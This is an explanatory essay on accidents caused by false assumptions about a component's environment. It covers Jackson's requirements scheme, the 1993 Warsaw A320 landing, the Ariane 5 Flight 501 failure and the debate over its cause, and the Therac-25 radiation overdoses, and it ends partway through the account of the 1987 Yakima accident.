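# Accidents Caused by Invalid Assumptions at System Boundaries, from Ariane 5 to the 737 MAX

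## What a boundary assumption is and how it becomes false

A machine can cause an accident even when its parts meet their specifications, if its designers made a false assumption about its surroundings. Well-known cases are the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the radiation overdoses from the Therac-25 treatment machine between 1985 and 1987, and the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. Ordinary faults played a part in some of these, but in all three the designers had assumed something about a component's surroundings that nobody checked well enough when the component went into a new machine or took on a larger role.

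A *system* is a set of parts that engineers put together for a purpose, and each part, such as a valve or a program, is a *component*. The *system boundary* separates what the designers control from what they must take as given. The *environment* is everything outside that boundary that the system interacts with, including people. Components have boundaries and environments too. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) gives the example of an operating system's kernel, its innermost program. For the kernel's developers, the environment is the rest of the computer and all the programs that run on it. A *boundary assumption* is a statement about a component's environment that must be true for the component to be safe.

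People draw the system boundary in different places. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, avoid the word "system" because some people use it for the hardware and software alone, and others for the machine together with its users and its whole environment. Daniel Jackson, in *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, puts human operators inside the system whenever its safety depends on how they behave, which makes their procedures part of the design work. Leaving operators outside also has an advantage, because designers then have to state what they expect of a pilot or a nurse as assumptions, which somebody can check.

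The subject has become current again because of how companies use AI. A *general-purpose model* is an AI model that its developer did not train for any one task. Companies build the same model into many products, each with different users, data and safeguards.

### Specification, assumptions and requirement

Michael Jackson's paper contains a simple scheme for seeing where a boundary assumption sits in an engineer's reasoning. The *requirement*, R, is a condition that the customer wants to be true out in the world. The *specification*, S, describes what the machine must do at its interface with the world, and it mentions only signals and events that both sides share. Between the two stand the *domain assumptions*, K: facts about the environment that hold whatever the machine does. (Jackson's own letter is E; K stands for domain knowledge.) The engineer has to establish that

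S, K ⊢ R

In words: from S and K together one can deduce R, with no further knowledge of the environment.

Jackson's example is a lift. R includes the condition that the car should stop level with the floor. The control software cannot detect the car's position directly, but it can switch the motor on and off and read a sensor at each floor. S therefore requires the software to switch the motor off, on the way up, when the floor's sensor comes on. K includes the facts that the sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor and that the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. The car therefore stops a quarter of an inch short, which is close enough. If wear in the winding gear lets the car coast for 12 inches, the software still meets S, but the car stops too high and passengers have to step down nearly four inches to get out.

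Tests and proofs of the software check it against S. Jackson insists that a programmer must be able to satisfy S without relying on any property of the environment, so that people who know nothing about lifts can write the code. A proof that the software satisfies S is therefore equally valid in every environment. The software switches off the motor at the sensor's signal whether the lift then coasts 8 inches or 12, and the proof does not show the engineer which lift she has. Verifying the software against S, however thoroughly, does not make K any less uncertain.

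K is also harder to pin down than S. A signal on a wire can be defined exactly, while a general statement about the physical world may have any number of exceptions. Even the terms in K can refer to something other than what people take them to mean. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, Jackson recalls, an indicator on the control panel showed a valve as shut when it was open. The indicator was connected to the current in the electromagnet that moved the valve, not to the valve itself.

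Somebody therefore has to argue for K separately, usually in a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Daniel Jackson, who writes of a "dependability case", wants it to list every assumption it does not justify, so that an outside certifier can see who is responsible for making each one true. If a product has no particular customer, there may be nobody to take responsibility for the assumption, and it becomes a disclaimer, such as a warning that an infusion pump may fail under water.

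### The Warsaw landing of 1993

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw, struck an embankment and caught fire. One of the six crew and one of the 64 passengers died. The *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) gives these details.

An airliner slows down after landing with spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Spoilers are panels on top of the wings that rise to destroy the remaining lift and put the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Reversers direct engine thrust forwards. Full spoilers or reverse thrust in flight could cause a crash, so the requirement R was that both should work on the runway and only there.

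The software could not directly sense whether the aircraft was on the runway. It had readings of the load on the shock absorber in each main landing-gear leg and the speed of the wheels. Under S, the reversers unlocked when both legs were compressed, which took at least 6,300 kg on each. The spoilers unlocked under the same condition, or when the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. K was the claim that these signals appear only when the aircraft is on the ground, and that they appear without delay once it is.

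The first half held at Warsaw, but the second did not, largely because of the weather. The tower had warned the crew of windshear, a sudden change of wind that can reduce an aircraft's lift close to the ground. Peter Ladkin's notes in *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* explain that pilots often carry extra speed as a reserve against windshear, and that if the loss of wind never comes, the surplus lift makes the aircraft float over the runway. This crew added about 20 knots. A storm front was crossing the airfield and the wind had shifted behind them, so they touched down with an 18-knot tailwind, above the limit of 10. The pilot held the right wing low to counter the crosswind, so only the right landing gear leg took a load.

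| Time (UTC) | Distance from start of runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 m | Right leg compressed; ground speed 170 knots |
| 15:33:52 | 1,113 m | Crew had set the reverser levers to full |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | Left leg compressed; software unlocked spoilers and reversers |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 m | Spoilers fully up |
| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | Reversers at full power |
| 15:34:19 | 2,800 m | End of runway; ground speed 72 knots |

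For nine seconds the aircraft ran along the runway with two of its three braking devices locked out, using up 755 of the runway's 2,800 metres. The recorder logged a landing-gear leg as down when the switch in its shock absorber closed, so the left wheels may well have been skimming the water before 15:33:57. The aircraft's weight closed both switches only once the airspeed had dropped to 136 knots and lift had decreased enough. The wheel brakes, which had a separate condition based on wheel rotation, took hold about four seconds after that. Water on the runway and three worn tyres then made the wheels aquaplane, or slide on a film of water, which weakened the braking.

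Many retellings simplify this. In Daniel Jackson's version, which he labels as simplified, the software waited for pulses from turning wheels, and the reversers stayed off because the wheels aquaplaned. In the commission's account, the reversers depended on load alone. Jackson's argument does not depend on this detail. He argues that if the designers had written the critical property as "on the ground", they might have looked harder at the belief that the sensor readings meant the same thing. That is plausible, though nobody can know whether it would have changed the design.

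The Warsaw commission concluded that the crew caused the accident by ignoring a tailwind that their instruments displayed and continuing the landing when they could still have climbed away. It added that the aircraft's design had limited the braking available, and that the operating manual lacked information on how much extra runway a fast landing needs. The commission put the average deceleration over the whole roll at about 2.1 metres per second squared. At that rate from the first touch, the aircraft would have stopped after roughly 2,600 metres, with some 200 metres to spare. This estimate is rough, and braking on water from the higher speed might have gone worse, but it suggests that the delay in braking was enough to turn a bad landing into a fatal one.

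The crew's part in the accident also fits into K. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* separates hypotheses, which are claims about how the world is, from expectations, which are claims about what people will do and may need procedures to support them. The A320's braking logic worked well if crews touched down near the normal landing speed and within the tailwind limit. Yet Lufthansa's manual allowed up to 20 extra knots in windshear if the runway was long enough, and its landing-distance tables gave no method for working out whether it was. Airbus's manual allowed 15, and Airbus afterwards warned against holding the excess until touchdown. No procedure supported the expectation, and when the expectation failed, the crew could not override the lock. The commission asked Airbus to study an emergency release.

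### Random failures and design errors

Nothing on the aircraft was broken when it touched down. Engineers distinguish *random hardware failures*, in which a part wears out or snaps unpredictably, from *systematic errors*, which are mistakes in the design or the specification. Engineers can measure the rate of random failures, and a spare unit is a good defence against them. If each of two units fails independently on one flight in a thousand, both fail on one flight in a million. A systematic error has no such rate of its own, because it produces the same result in every copy whenever the same conditions return. Any A320 with that logic, landing in that way, would have kept its reversers locked.

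A backup unit doesn't help if it rests on the same false assumption as the primary, because both fail on the same flight. If each unit fails on one flight in a thousand and the failures are independent, both fail together on one flight in a million. A shared false assumption brings that rate back to one in a thousand or worse. The failure of several units from one shared cause is called *common-cause failure*. Daniel Jackson considers a dependability case unsound if it assumes without good grounds that components fail independently.

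### Four ways for an assumption to become false

The assumption at Warsaw was probably never quite true of fast landings on one landing gear leg, but it held well enough for the landings crews usually made. In many other accidents, the assumption was sound until something changed.

The simplest way for a boundary assumption to become false is for the system to move to a new environment. On Ariane 4, a number in the guidance software could not grow too large because of how the rocket flew. Ariane 5's engineers reused the software on a rocket that flew differently.

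A boundary assumption can also become false when somebody removes a protection around the component. The assumption is that something else will stop a wrong command from the software, and the programmers may never have known they were relying on it. The Therac-25 ran old software without the old interlocks, devices that physically block a dangerous state whatever the software commands. The accident did involve plain programming errors, which is how Michael Jackson classified it, but interlocks are meant to keep such errors from killing people.

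An assumption can also fail because the component's own function grows. If an automatic device can move a control surface only slightly, it hardly matters whether the crew reacts in three seconds or thirty. If the device is later allowed to move the surface further, the reaction time becomes critical, even though the assumption about the crew in the safety analysis is unchanged. On the 737 MAX, Boeing expanded a function of this kind and relied on an assumed pilot response.

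Finally, the environment can change while the component stays where it is. Van Lamsweerde's running example is a controller that releases a car's handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver wants to move off. Starting an air conditioner also speeds up the engine, so if one is added to a car that never had one, the handbrake can release on a hill with nobody at the wheel. Michael Jackson adds that the new machine itself changes the environment, since people alter their habits and lose or gain skills, so K has to describe the world as it will be after installation. This is the hardest of the four to catch, because a change in drivers or traffic may involve no engineering decision to review, whereas reusing a component, deleting an interlock and enlarging a function all do.

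*Rely-guarantee reasoning* is a formal version of the bargain between a component and its environment. Cliff Jones developed it in the early 1980s for programs that run side by side and share data. The developer of a component writes down what the component relies on and what it guarantees in return. If the environment meets those conditions, the component delivers its output; if not, any behaviour is consistent with the contract. Jackson and Zave describe the control of a zoo turnstile in a similar way, without using the name. As long as the controller sends "unlock" and "lock" signals alternately, nobody can push through a locked barrier. Jackson and Zave refuse to state what happens if the signals come in another order, because they do not know. The mechanism might ignore the signal, jam or break. To join two components safely, an engineer must show that each one guarantees what the other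 relies on. This work falls to the *integrator*, the organisation that builds a component into its own product, since the supplier may never see that product. The integrator can check only the conditions that somebody wrote down. If a contract for the A320's reversers had listed "both legs carry 6,300 kg within a second or two of touchdown", someone at Lufthansa could have checked the extra 20 knots in the airline's manual against it.

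## Ariane 5: a number that could not be too large on Ariane 4

The engineers of Europe's Ariane rockets had agreed on reasons why certain numbers in the guidance software would never grow too large, but nobody checked whether those reasons held for Ariane 5's trajectory.

The first Ariane 5 took off from Kourou in French Guiana on 4 June 1996, carrying scientific experiments. About half a minute after lift-off it swerved, broke up and exploded. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) estimates that the accident lost roughly 1.9 billion French francs, or $370 million, and delayed the programme by a year. The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency, CNES, appointed an independent Inquiry Board, which finished its work in little more than a month. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), by the Board's chairman, traces the failure back step by step. Later critics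 accepted his sequence of events but disagreed about what to call the cause.

### Forty seconds of a useless calculation

To steer a rocket, the main computer needs a steady supply of data on which way the rocket points and how it is moving. On Ariane 5 the data came from an *inertial reference system*, a box with gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer. The rocket carried two of these units with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it so that the main computer could switch over at once if the active unit failed. The design was practically the same as the one on Ariane 4.

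Before launch, each unit must work out which way is down and which way is north. Its *alignment function*, a part of the software, does this from the pull of gravity and the rotation of the Earth, assuming that the rocket is standing still in a known place. It also calculates a number called the horizontal bias, or BH, which indicates how precise the alignment is and depends on the horizontal velocity that the sensors measure. After lift-off the calculation is meaningless, because the software treats the rocket's movement as errors in the sensors.

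The function nevertheless kept running after the unit entered flight mode because of how Ariane 4's countdown worked. An Ariane 4 unit entered flight mode nine seconds before ignition, and five seconds before ignition the launcher began operations that took several hours to reset. If controllers stopped the countdown between those two moments, they could restart it quickly, provided the units were still aligned. A new alignment took 45 minutes or more, and a short launch window might close in the meantime. The function ran for 50 seconds because the ground equipment needed that long to regain full control of the launcher. Launch crews used the feature once, on Flight 33 in 1989.

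Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need the feature. The project kept it "for commonality reasons", and the Board presumed that the engineers had thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

| Time from main engine ignition | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 s | Units enter flight mode; the alignment function's 50 seconds begin |
| about +7 s | Lift-off |
| +36.7 s | BH exceeds its limit in the backup unit, which stops |
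| about 0.05 s later | The active unit stops for the same reason |
| +39 s | The rocket breaks up and its self-destruct system fires |
| +47 s | The alignment function would have ended |

The software stored BH as a 64-bit floating-point number, which can hold very large values, and converted it to a 16-bit signed integer. The largest value that integer can hold is 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767, because half of its 2¹⁶ = 65,536 bit patterns represent negative numbers. Ariane 5 accelerated hard and flew a different early trajectory, and its horizontal velocity built up five times as fast as Ariane 4's. When BH exceeded 32,767, the conversion failed and the program raised an *exception*, a signal that the processor cannot carry out an instruction.

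The unit's specification required it to respond to any exception by reporting the failure on the data bus (the shared line to the main computer), storing the circumstances in permanent memory and shutting down its processor. The backup unit did this first, then the active unit, which left the main computer with no working unit to switch to. The active unit now sent a diagnostic pattern over the bus, and the main computer processed it as flight data. The computer then commanded the booster nozzles, and shortly afterwards the main engine's nozzle, to swing as far as they would go, to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned until it was meeting the air at an angle of more than 20 degrees, and the aerodynamic loads tore the boosters from the main stage.

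Little of this is in doubt. Searchers found both units in the mangrove swamp and savanna east of the launch pad, and investigators read the record of the failure from their memories. They also ran the unit's software on a computer with the flight's actual trajectory, and it failed in the same way. The units had no other fault, and Lions describes them as "still healthy" when they switched themselves off, about ten seconds before the alignment function would have ended anyway.

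### Why the assumption looked safe

In Michael Jackson's scheme, the domain assumptions K for the inertial unit included the claim that BH stays below the limit while the alignment function runs. The engineers had examined every operation in the software that could raise an exception, found seven variables whose conversion might overflow, and protected four of them.

Protecting a variable took little code. An article on the French community site LinuxFr.org, *Bogues de logiciel et bogues de management 737 max et autres catastrophes*, reproduces what it presents as the unit's source code for the vertical bias, the counterpart of BH. If the value is above 32,767, the program stores 32,767 instead, and it limits values at the lower end in the same way. The article is not an official source, but the code is consistent with the Board's description of protected variables.

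Every such check takes processor time, however, and the project had set a maximum load of 80% for the unit's computer. The engineers therefore left three variables unprotected, including BH, reasoning that these variables either had physical limits or stayed well below the maximum. For Ariane 4 this was correct. Its horizontal velocity cannot grow enough in the first 40 seconds of flight to push BH past the limit, even with a margin allowed. No Ariane 4 with this type of unit had failed in this way.

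K was true on Ariane 4, but nobody had shown that it was. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables. It also found that when the engineers decided to leave BH unprotected, nobody had analysed or fully understood what values it might take after lift-off.

Partners at several levels of contract had jointly decided to leave BH unprotected, but the Board found nothing in the source code to explain why. The explanation was in the project's documents, where Lions writes that it was unintentionally hidden from outside reviewers by the sheer volume of paperwork.

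To see that BH would overflow, an engineer needed both the unit's limit and the rocket's trajectory. The partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements and specification that the unit's supplier worked from. Lions calls this agreement even more important than the missing analysis, but his public report gives no reason for it. Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, takes it as a sign that the partners believed the two rockets' flight profiles were much the same.

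The shutdown rule also rested on a false assumption, that an exception means a broken part. The Lions report attributes the rule to a culture in the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures, which a backup unit can cover. On Flight 501 both units shut down, and neither could restart because it is hard to recalculate attitude after a shutdown. The supplier had followed its specification here too.

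### Tests without the real units

The supplier tested the inertial unit rigorously against environmental factors, beyond the conditions it expected on Ariane 5, but not with Ariane 5's countdown, flight sequence and trajectory. A test bench can't reproduce a rocket's acceleration, but engineers can feed simulated accelerometer signals into the unit's computer while a turntable rotates the unit. According to the Lions report, this test would definitely have exposed the failure.

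Tests at the prime contractor's Functional Simulation Facility were another chance to catch the error. Engineers ran many *closed-loop* simulations of the complete flight, in which steering commands change the simulated rocket's motion and the new motion changes the sensor data. The simulations included much of the real equipment, but specially written software modules replaced the inertial units. Engineers used the real units there only to test electrical connections and basic communication on the bus.

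The original plan had been different. The project had recognised that the real units should be in the loop and had chosen a method, which was to replace the output of their sensors with simulated signals. In 1992 it reversed the decision, for four reasons:

- The units should already count as fully qualified at equipment level.
- The facility's electronics could not produce test signals precise enough to check the accuracy of the navigation software.
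- Engineers can simulate failures only with a model and not with real equipment.
- The unit worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulation in steps of 6, which complicated the connection and might reduce the precision further.

The Board accepted all four as technically valid but still thought the decision was wrong. Checking precision was the least important use of a full system test, since analysis and computer simulation can show how accurate the guidance is. The test would hardly have needed precise signals to reveal that BH was going to exceed its limit.

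The claim that the units were fully qualified looks worst in hindsight. The test plan required each level of testing to check what the level below could not. Engineers left the units out of the system-level tests because they considered them covered at the equipment level, but the supplier had not tested them on the Ariane 5 trajectory because it was not in the specification. Each decision was defensible if the other group had done what was assumed. Lions saw a definite risk in treating the unit as validated by its own qualification or by its earlier use on Ariane 4.

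The programme's design reviewers had dealt with thousands of problems, but they did not fully analyse the limits of the alignment software or consider what might happen if it ran in flight. They also did not notice that the tests could not reveal those limits. The Board counted the review process as a contributory factor.

### What the Board asked for

Lions observes that the unit's specification did not list the operational restrictions that followed from its implementation. He thinks such a "declaration of limitation" should be mandatory for every mission-critical device, and that one for this unit would have helped to show that it did not suit Ariane 5's trajectory. Suppliers of safety-related components now put statements of this kind in a *safety manual*. The limit of 32,767 was a by-product of choosing 16 bits and was never a requirement, so nobody could have found it by reading what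 the unit was supposed to do.

The Board made 14 recommendations. R1 was to switch off the alignment function immediately after lift-off and, more generally, to run no software in flight that the flight does not need. R3 was to never let a sensor stop sending its best available data. R4 was to hold a software qualification review for every item of equipment that contains software. The prime contractor was to take part, and the reviewers were to see all restrictions on the equipment's use. R5 was to find every implicit assumption in the flight code about the values that equipment supplies, and to check each one against the restrictions on that equipment. R10 was to include trajectory data in specifications and test requirements.

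R1 would have saved Flight 501 by preventing the overflow. R3 probably would have too, because the units' attitude measurements were sound. With R3, though, a broken unit could keep sending plausible but wrong numbers, which is harder to detect than a unit that stops sending data. R4 and R10 deal with how the error arose. R4 gives the unit's limits to the people responsible for the whole rocket, and R10 gives the rocket's trajectory to the supplier. Either group could have compared the limits with the trajectory if it had held both.

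In its press release *Ariane 501* (23 July 1996), ESA promised to act on all the recommendations. One of its measures was to improve communication between equipment suppliers and system engineers. Suppliers were to report how an item behaves normally and when it fails, and system engineers were to tell them how the item would be used in flight. This exchange is similar to rely-guarantee reasoning.

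The Board wanted the engineers to assume that software is faulty until the best current methods can show that it is correct, whereas they had assumed it was correct until shown to be at fault.

### Would a written precondition have saved the rocket?

The Board attributed the loss of guidance data to "specification and design errors" in the unit's software. Several computer scientists disagreed with that wording, and some proposed a remedy.

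Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, called the cause a reuse specification error. In *design by contract*, programmers attach to each piece of software its *preconditions*, which say what must be true of the input, and its *postconditions*, which say what the software then delivers. Meyer's programming language, Eiffel, has built-in support for both. In Eiffel, the routine that converted BH would have begun with a line requiring `horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias`. They write that the limit was on record, but in an obscure part of a mission document and not in the code. They thought that such a language and method would "probably" have prevented the crash, and gave three ways it might have done so.

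The precondition could have been checked in flight, though Jézéquel and Meyer themselves doubt that the project would have allowed this, given the limit on processor load. The check would not have helped, because the program already detected the overflow and raised an exception. A violated precondition would have raised one a moment earlier, and the unit's specification required a shutdown after any exception.

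The precondition could also have been active during testing, but no test exposed the unit to Ariane 5's trajectory, so none would have violated it. In a test that did use the trajectory, the unit would have shut down with or without the precondition, which would only have helped the engineers find the cause faster.

That leaves the precondition as documentation, which Jézéquel and Meyer consider its most important use. They argue that any competent test team would have checked every call against its precondition and seen at once that the Ariane 5 software did not meet the conditions of the Ariane 4 routine. Garlington, who had written flight-control software for American fighter aircraft, listed what would have to happen for this to work. The programmers would have to write the precondition and get it right. Someone with the right expertise would have to read it in the code, although senior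 system engineers often prefer English documents. That person would have to give it enough attention among many others, and have the information to see that it was false.

He poked fun at the example itself. In the version he criticised, which Jézéquel and Meyer published on the web, the routine takes an integer as its input, although the failure came in converting a floating-point number to an integer. The overflow would have happened before the program reached the precondition. In the printed version the input is a floating-point number, so that objection does not apply. Both versions lack a lower bound, so they would accept a negative number too large in magnitude for the integer type. These slips in a two-page article are easy to correct, but they show that people can make mistakes in a contract just as they can in code.

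Garlington's doubt that the Ariane engineers would have written the precondition at all is less convincing. They had already gone through the code and identified BH as one of seven variables at risk. Writing the limit next to the conversion would have taken one line, and they could have left the check inactive to save processor time.

His strongest point is that reviewers would not have had the information they needed at hand. A reviewer at the supplier who came across the line would have needed to know how large BH would become on Ariane 5, and the partners had left the trajectory out of the specification. A reviewer at the prime contractor could have obtained the trajectory, but the prime contractor had taken part in the decision to omit it. Even with the trajectory, a reviewer would have had to calculate or simulate BH, which came out of an alignment calculation that makes no sense in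 a moving rocket. "Immediately" therefore overstates how quickly a precondition would have revealed the problem.

Garlington concluded that the project did not need design by contract to find this fault, because an integrated test would have found it without any change to the code. The Board had already said much the same. Tom DeMarco, a well-known writer on software projects, was wrong when he wrote to the magazine that almost no other defence was likely to have caught the problem.

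Jézéquel collected the argument on a web page, where he conceded that contracts are neither sufficient nor strictly necessary but maintained that a component's specification must be checked before the component is reused in a new context. Another contributor to the page, Robert Dewar, an advocate of the rival language Ada, found the claim about Eiffel "entirely unconvincing" but agreed that the accident shows why interfaces should state what they require of their users. Wes Groleau, a software engineer, thought that Jézéquel and Meyer should have written "might have" instead of "probably". Groleau's wording seems about right. A precondition would have put the limit where a reviewer could find it, which is what the Board wanted from its declaration of limitations, but someone would still have had to check the limit against Ariane 5's trajectory.

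### A software error or a system-engineering error

Le Lann, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, thought both the Board and its critics had misidentified the cause. He attributed the failure to faults in *system engineering*, the work of turning the customer's needs and the facts about the surroundings into a complete specification for each module before anyone builds it. In his view, the software engineers had made no design errors.

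Le Lann distinguishes two kinds of variable. Some exist only inside a program, and its programmer is responsible for knowing how large they can get. Others, such as a rocket's horizontal velocity, come from outside, and physics determines their range. BH depends on horizontal velocity, and a programmer cannot be expected to know how fast Ariane 5 will move sideways after 30 seconds. An engineer responsible for the whole rocket therefore has to supply the range, which determines how much memory BH needs. Le Lann argues that if the same conversion had been built as an electronic circuit with a 16-bit result, the flight would have failed in the same way and the Board would have had to report a hardware design error.

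He traced the failure to three omissions at the start of the project. Nobody had listed all the variables that come from outside or specified that the alignment function must not run after lift-off. Nobody had stated how reliable the inertial data had to be or how a unit might fail, so the designers implicitly assumed that at most one unit would fail, and that it would do so silently.

The facts support much of this argument. Partners at several levels had agreed to leave BH unprotected and to omit the trajectory, so the error was not only the programmers'. ESA itself spoke of shortcomings in the system approach to the software. In *The Ariane 5 Failure*, his guide to the debate, Peter Ladkin calls the argument compelling.

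Le Lann exaggerates his disagreement with the Board, though. Lions criticises the specification, the system tests and the reviews at length, and R4 and R10 are system-engineering measures. Le Lann's remarks on backup units are also inconsistent. He concedes that a third identical unit would not have saved the flight, yet suggests that the main computers could have made up for the missing check on BH by comparing values from several units and discarding faulty ones. On Flight 501 every identical unit would have stopped, leaving the main computers with no correct values to choose.

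His account also fits a new design better than a reused one. When engineers order a new unit, they can calculate the range of BH first and make the memory large enough. The memory in an existing unit already has a fixed size, and the system engineer has to find out from someone what it is. Le Lann does allow an old design to be reused if the problem it solved was at least as demanding as the new one. Applying this rule requires writing down both problems and comparing them, which Jézéquel also asked for.

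Each camp was also promoting its own remedy, Meyer his programming language and Le Lann's group a method of system engineering based on proofs, which Le Lann recommended for other space programmes. Neither could point to a comparable rocket on which its remedy had caught a comparable error. *Ariane 5* (Nuseibeh, 1997) set out the diagnoses by profession. Programmers blamed the unprotected conversion, designers the shutdown rule, requirements engineers the needless function, testers the missing test and managers the reviews. Nuseibeh accepted them all, but remarked that the people offering them were researchers, and that practitioners were much less enthusiastic about taking the blame.

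Nuseibeh himself blames poor risk management. He argues that leaving BH unprotected to save processor time was the right decision when the engineers made it, but became wrong when the requirements changed and nobody reviewed it. The Board's findings suggest that the decision was less well founded than that, but he is right that it needed review when the requirements changed. When Ariane 5 replaced Ariane 4, the engineers should have reviewed every decision that depended on how the rocket flew, starting with a list of them.

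Most of the proposed remedies depend on R10 because they need the Ariane 5 trajectory. Without it, a tester has no realistic signals to inject, a reviewer cannot tell whether a precondition holds, and Le Lann's system engineer cannot calculate the range of BH. The exceptions are measures that would have made the overflow impossible or harmless, such as switching the alignment function off at lift-off or, very probably, capping BH at 32,767 as the program did with other variables. An engineer could have taken either step without knowing anything about Ariane 5.

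## Therac-25: old software without the old interlocks

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. The case is messier than Ariane 5, whose inertial units did what their specification required, because the Therac-25's software contained programming errors. At least one of those errors was also in the software of the older Therac-20, where it blew fuses but injured nobody. The Therac-20 had circuits that kept the beam off, and the manufacturer had left much of that protection out of the Therac-25.

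Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, made the Therac-25. No inquiry board examined the accidents, and the fullest account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993). Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist, and Clark Turner, a lawyer studying under her, worked from lawsuits, letters and the files of the American regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They had to infer much of what they wrote about AECL's software development.

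### One beam for two treatments

A medical accelerator fires a beam of electrons, which can destroy a tumour in shallow tissue. To reach deeper tissue, the machine aims the electrons at a target, which gives off X-rays. The Therac-25 offered both treatments, and a turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. In the electron position, magnets spread the beam to a safe intensity. In the X-ray position, the beam hit the target, and the X-rays passed through a cone-shaped *flattener* that evened them out. The turntable also had a field-light position, with a mirror and a lamp that showed the operator where the beam would fall. Nobody expected a beam in that position, so it had no sensor to measure the dose.

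The flattener absorbs most of the radiation that reaches it, so the machine needs about 100 times as much electron current to deliver a useful dose of X-rays as it does for electron treatment. If it fires at that current with the turntable in the wrong position, nothing absorbs or spreads the beam, and the patient receives all of it on a small spot.

### What AECL reused and what it left out

AECL and a French company, CGR, had earlier built the Therac-6, which produced only X-rays, and the Therac-20, which also offered electron treatment. Both were existing CGR accelerators with a small computer added for convenience. They could work without the computer, and they kept their standard interlocks. The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the spreading of the electron beam.

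AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer from the start. Because the computer could monitor the hardware, the company used software checks in place of many of the interlocks that had traditionally kept the beam from firing when the turntable was out of place.

A single programmer developed the Therac-25 software over several years, starting from the Therac-6 program, and AECL also reused Therac-20 routines for electron treatment. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know about the Therac-20 routines until the same bug turned up in both machines. He told users that AECL had tested the software for 2,700 hours, but when they questioned him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

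One of the old routines' domain assumptions (K in Michael Jackson's scheme) was that the hardware would block a dangerous beam whatever the program did. This was true on the Therac-20 but mostly false on the Therac-25. There is no sign that anyone at AECL had written the assumption down, and Leveson and Turner report an FDA reviewer's complaint that AECL seemed to have no proper software specification.

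American regulation did little to reveal the change. The FDA required the manufacturer only to submit a notification showing that the Therac-25 was substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to a product already on the market.

### Six overdoses

The clinics measured absorbed radiation in rads, and a typical single treatment is about 200 rads. A whole-body dose of 500 rads kills about half the people who receive it. The patients received far more than 500 rads, though on a small part of the body.

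| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of her shoulder and arm |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of her cancer in November; would have needed a new hip |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but much lower than in 1987 | Needed surgery and skin grafts; minor disability |
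| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died of complications five months later |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Over 4,000 in the hospital's test, 25,000 in AECL's | Brain injury; died three weeks later |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April of complications; already had terminal cancer |

These doses are rough estimates. When clinics reproduced the fault, the doses varied enormously because the software started the beam at a different pulse rate on each machine.

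The operators had little chance of noticing the overdoses. The sensors that measured the dose saturated under such an intense beam and gave a low reading. At Tyler in March 1986, the display showed 6 units delivered out of 202 requested, along with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, up to 40 times a day at one clinic, and the operator could resume by pressing the P key. She pressed it, and the beam struck the patient again as he was getting up to find help. The video monitor was unplugged that day and the intercom was broken, so she could not see or hear him. At Hamilton, the display showed "no dose" after every attempt, and the operator pressed P four times.

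### An edit within eight seconds

Nobody knows which faults caused the accidents at Marietta and Hamilton or the earlier one at Yakima. The Tyler fault is well understood because the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator after the second accident until they could reproduce it. The Therac-25's computer ran several tasks side by side, and they exchanged information through variables that each could read and change. Leveson and Turner reconstruct the sequence from AECL's description to the FDA:

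1. The operator types "x" for X-rays out of habit, although the patient needs electrons, and moves down the screen to the command line. The software records that data entry is complete.
2. The data-entry routine reads the "x", selects the beam settings for X-rays and begins to set the magnets that bend the beam. This takes about eight seconds.
3. The operator notices her mistake, moves the cursor up, changes "x" to "e" and returns to the command line before the eight seconds are over.
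4. Another task reads the "e" and turns the turntable to the electron position.
5. The data-entry routine misses the change. While it sets the magnets it calls a delay routine several times, and the delay routine looks for edits only if a certain flag is set. By mistake, the delay routine clears that flag at the end of its first call.
6. The magnets are ready, data entry counts as complete, and the screen shows "beam ready". The beam settings are for X-rays and the turntable is in position for electrons.

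No part of the software compared the beam settings with the position of the turntable. On the Therac-20, the protective circuits kept the beam off when the two did not match.

The fault also depended on how fast people typed. Operators had complained that data entry took too long, so before AECL installed the first machine, it changed the software to let them copy treatment data by pressing the return key. An experienced operator could then correct the mode and get back to the command line within a few seconds, faster than most people testing the machine would have been. After the March accident, AECL engineers spent a day trying to reproduce Malfunction 54 without success, and one reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. The clinic put the machine back into service on 7 April, four days before the next accident. Even after Hager had found the cause, an AECL engineer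 could not reproduce the error until Hager told him to type quickly.

### A counter that returned to zero

The accident at Yakima in 1987 had a different cause. The operator had turned the turntable to the field-light position to check where the beam would fall, then pressed a "set" button or typed the command to return it to the treatment position.

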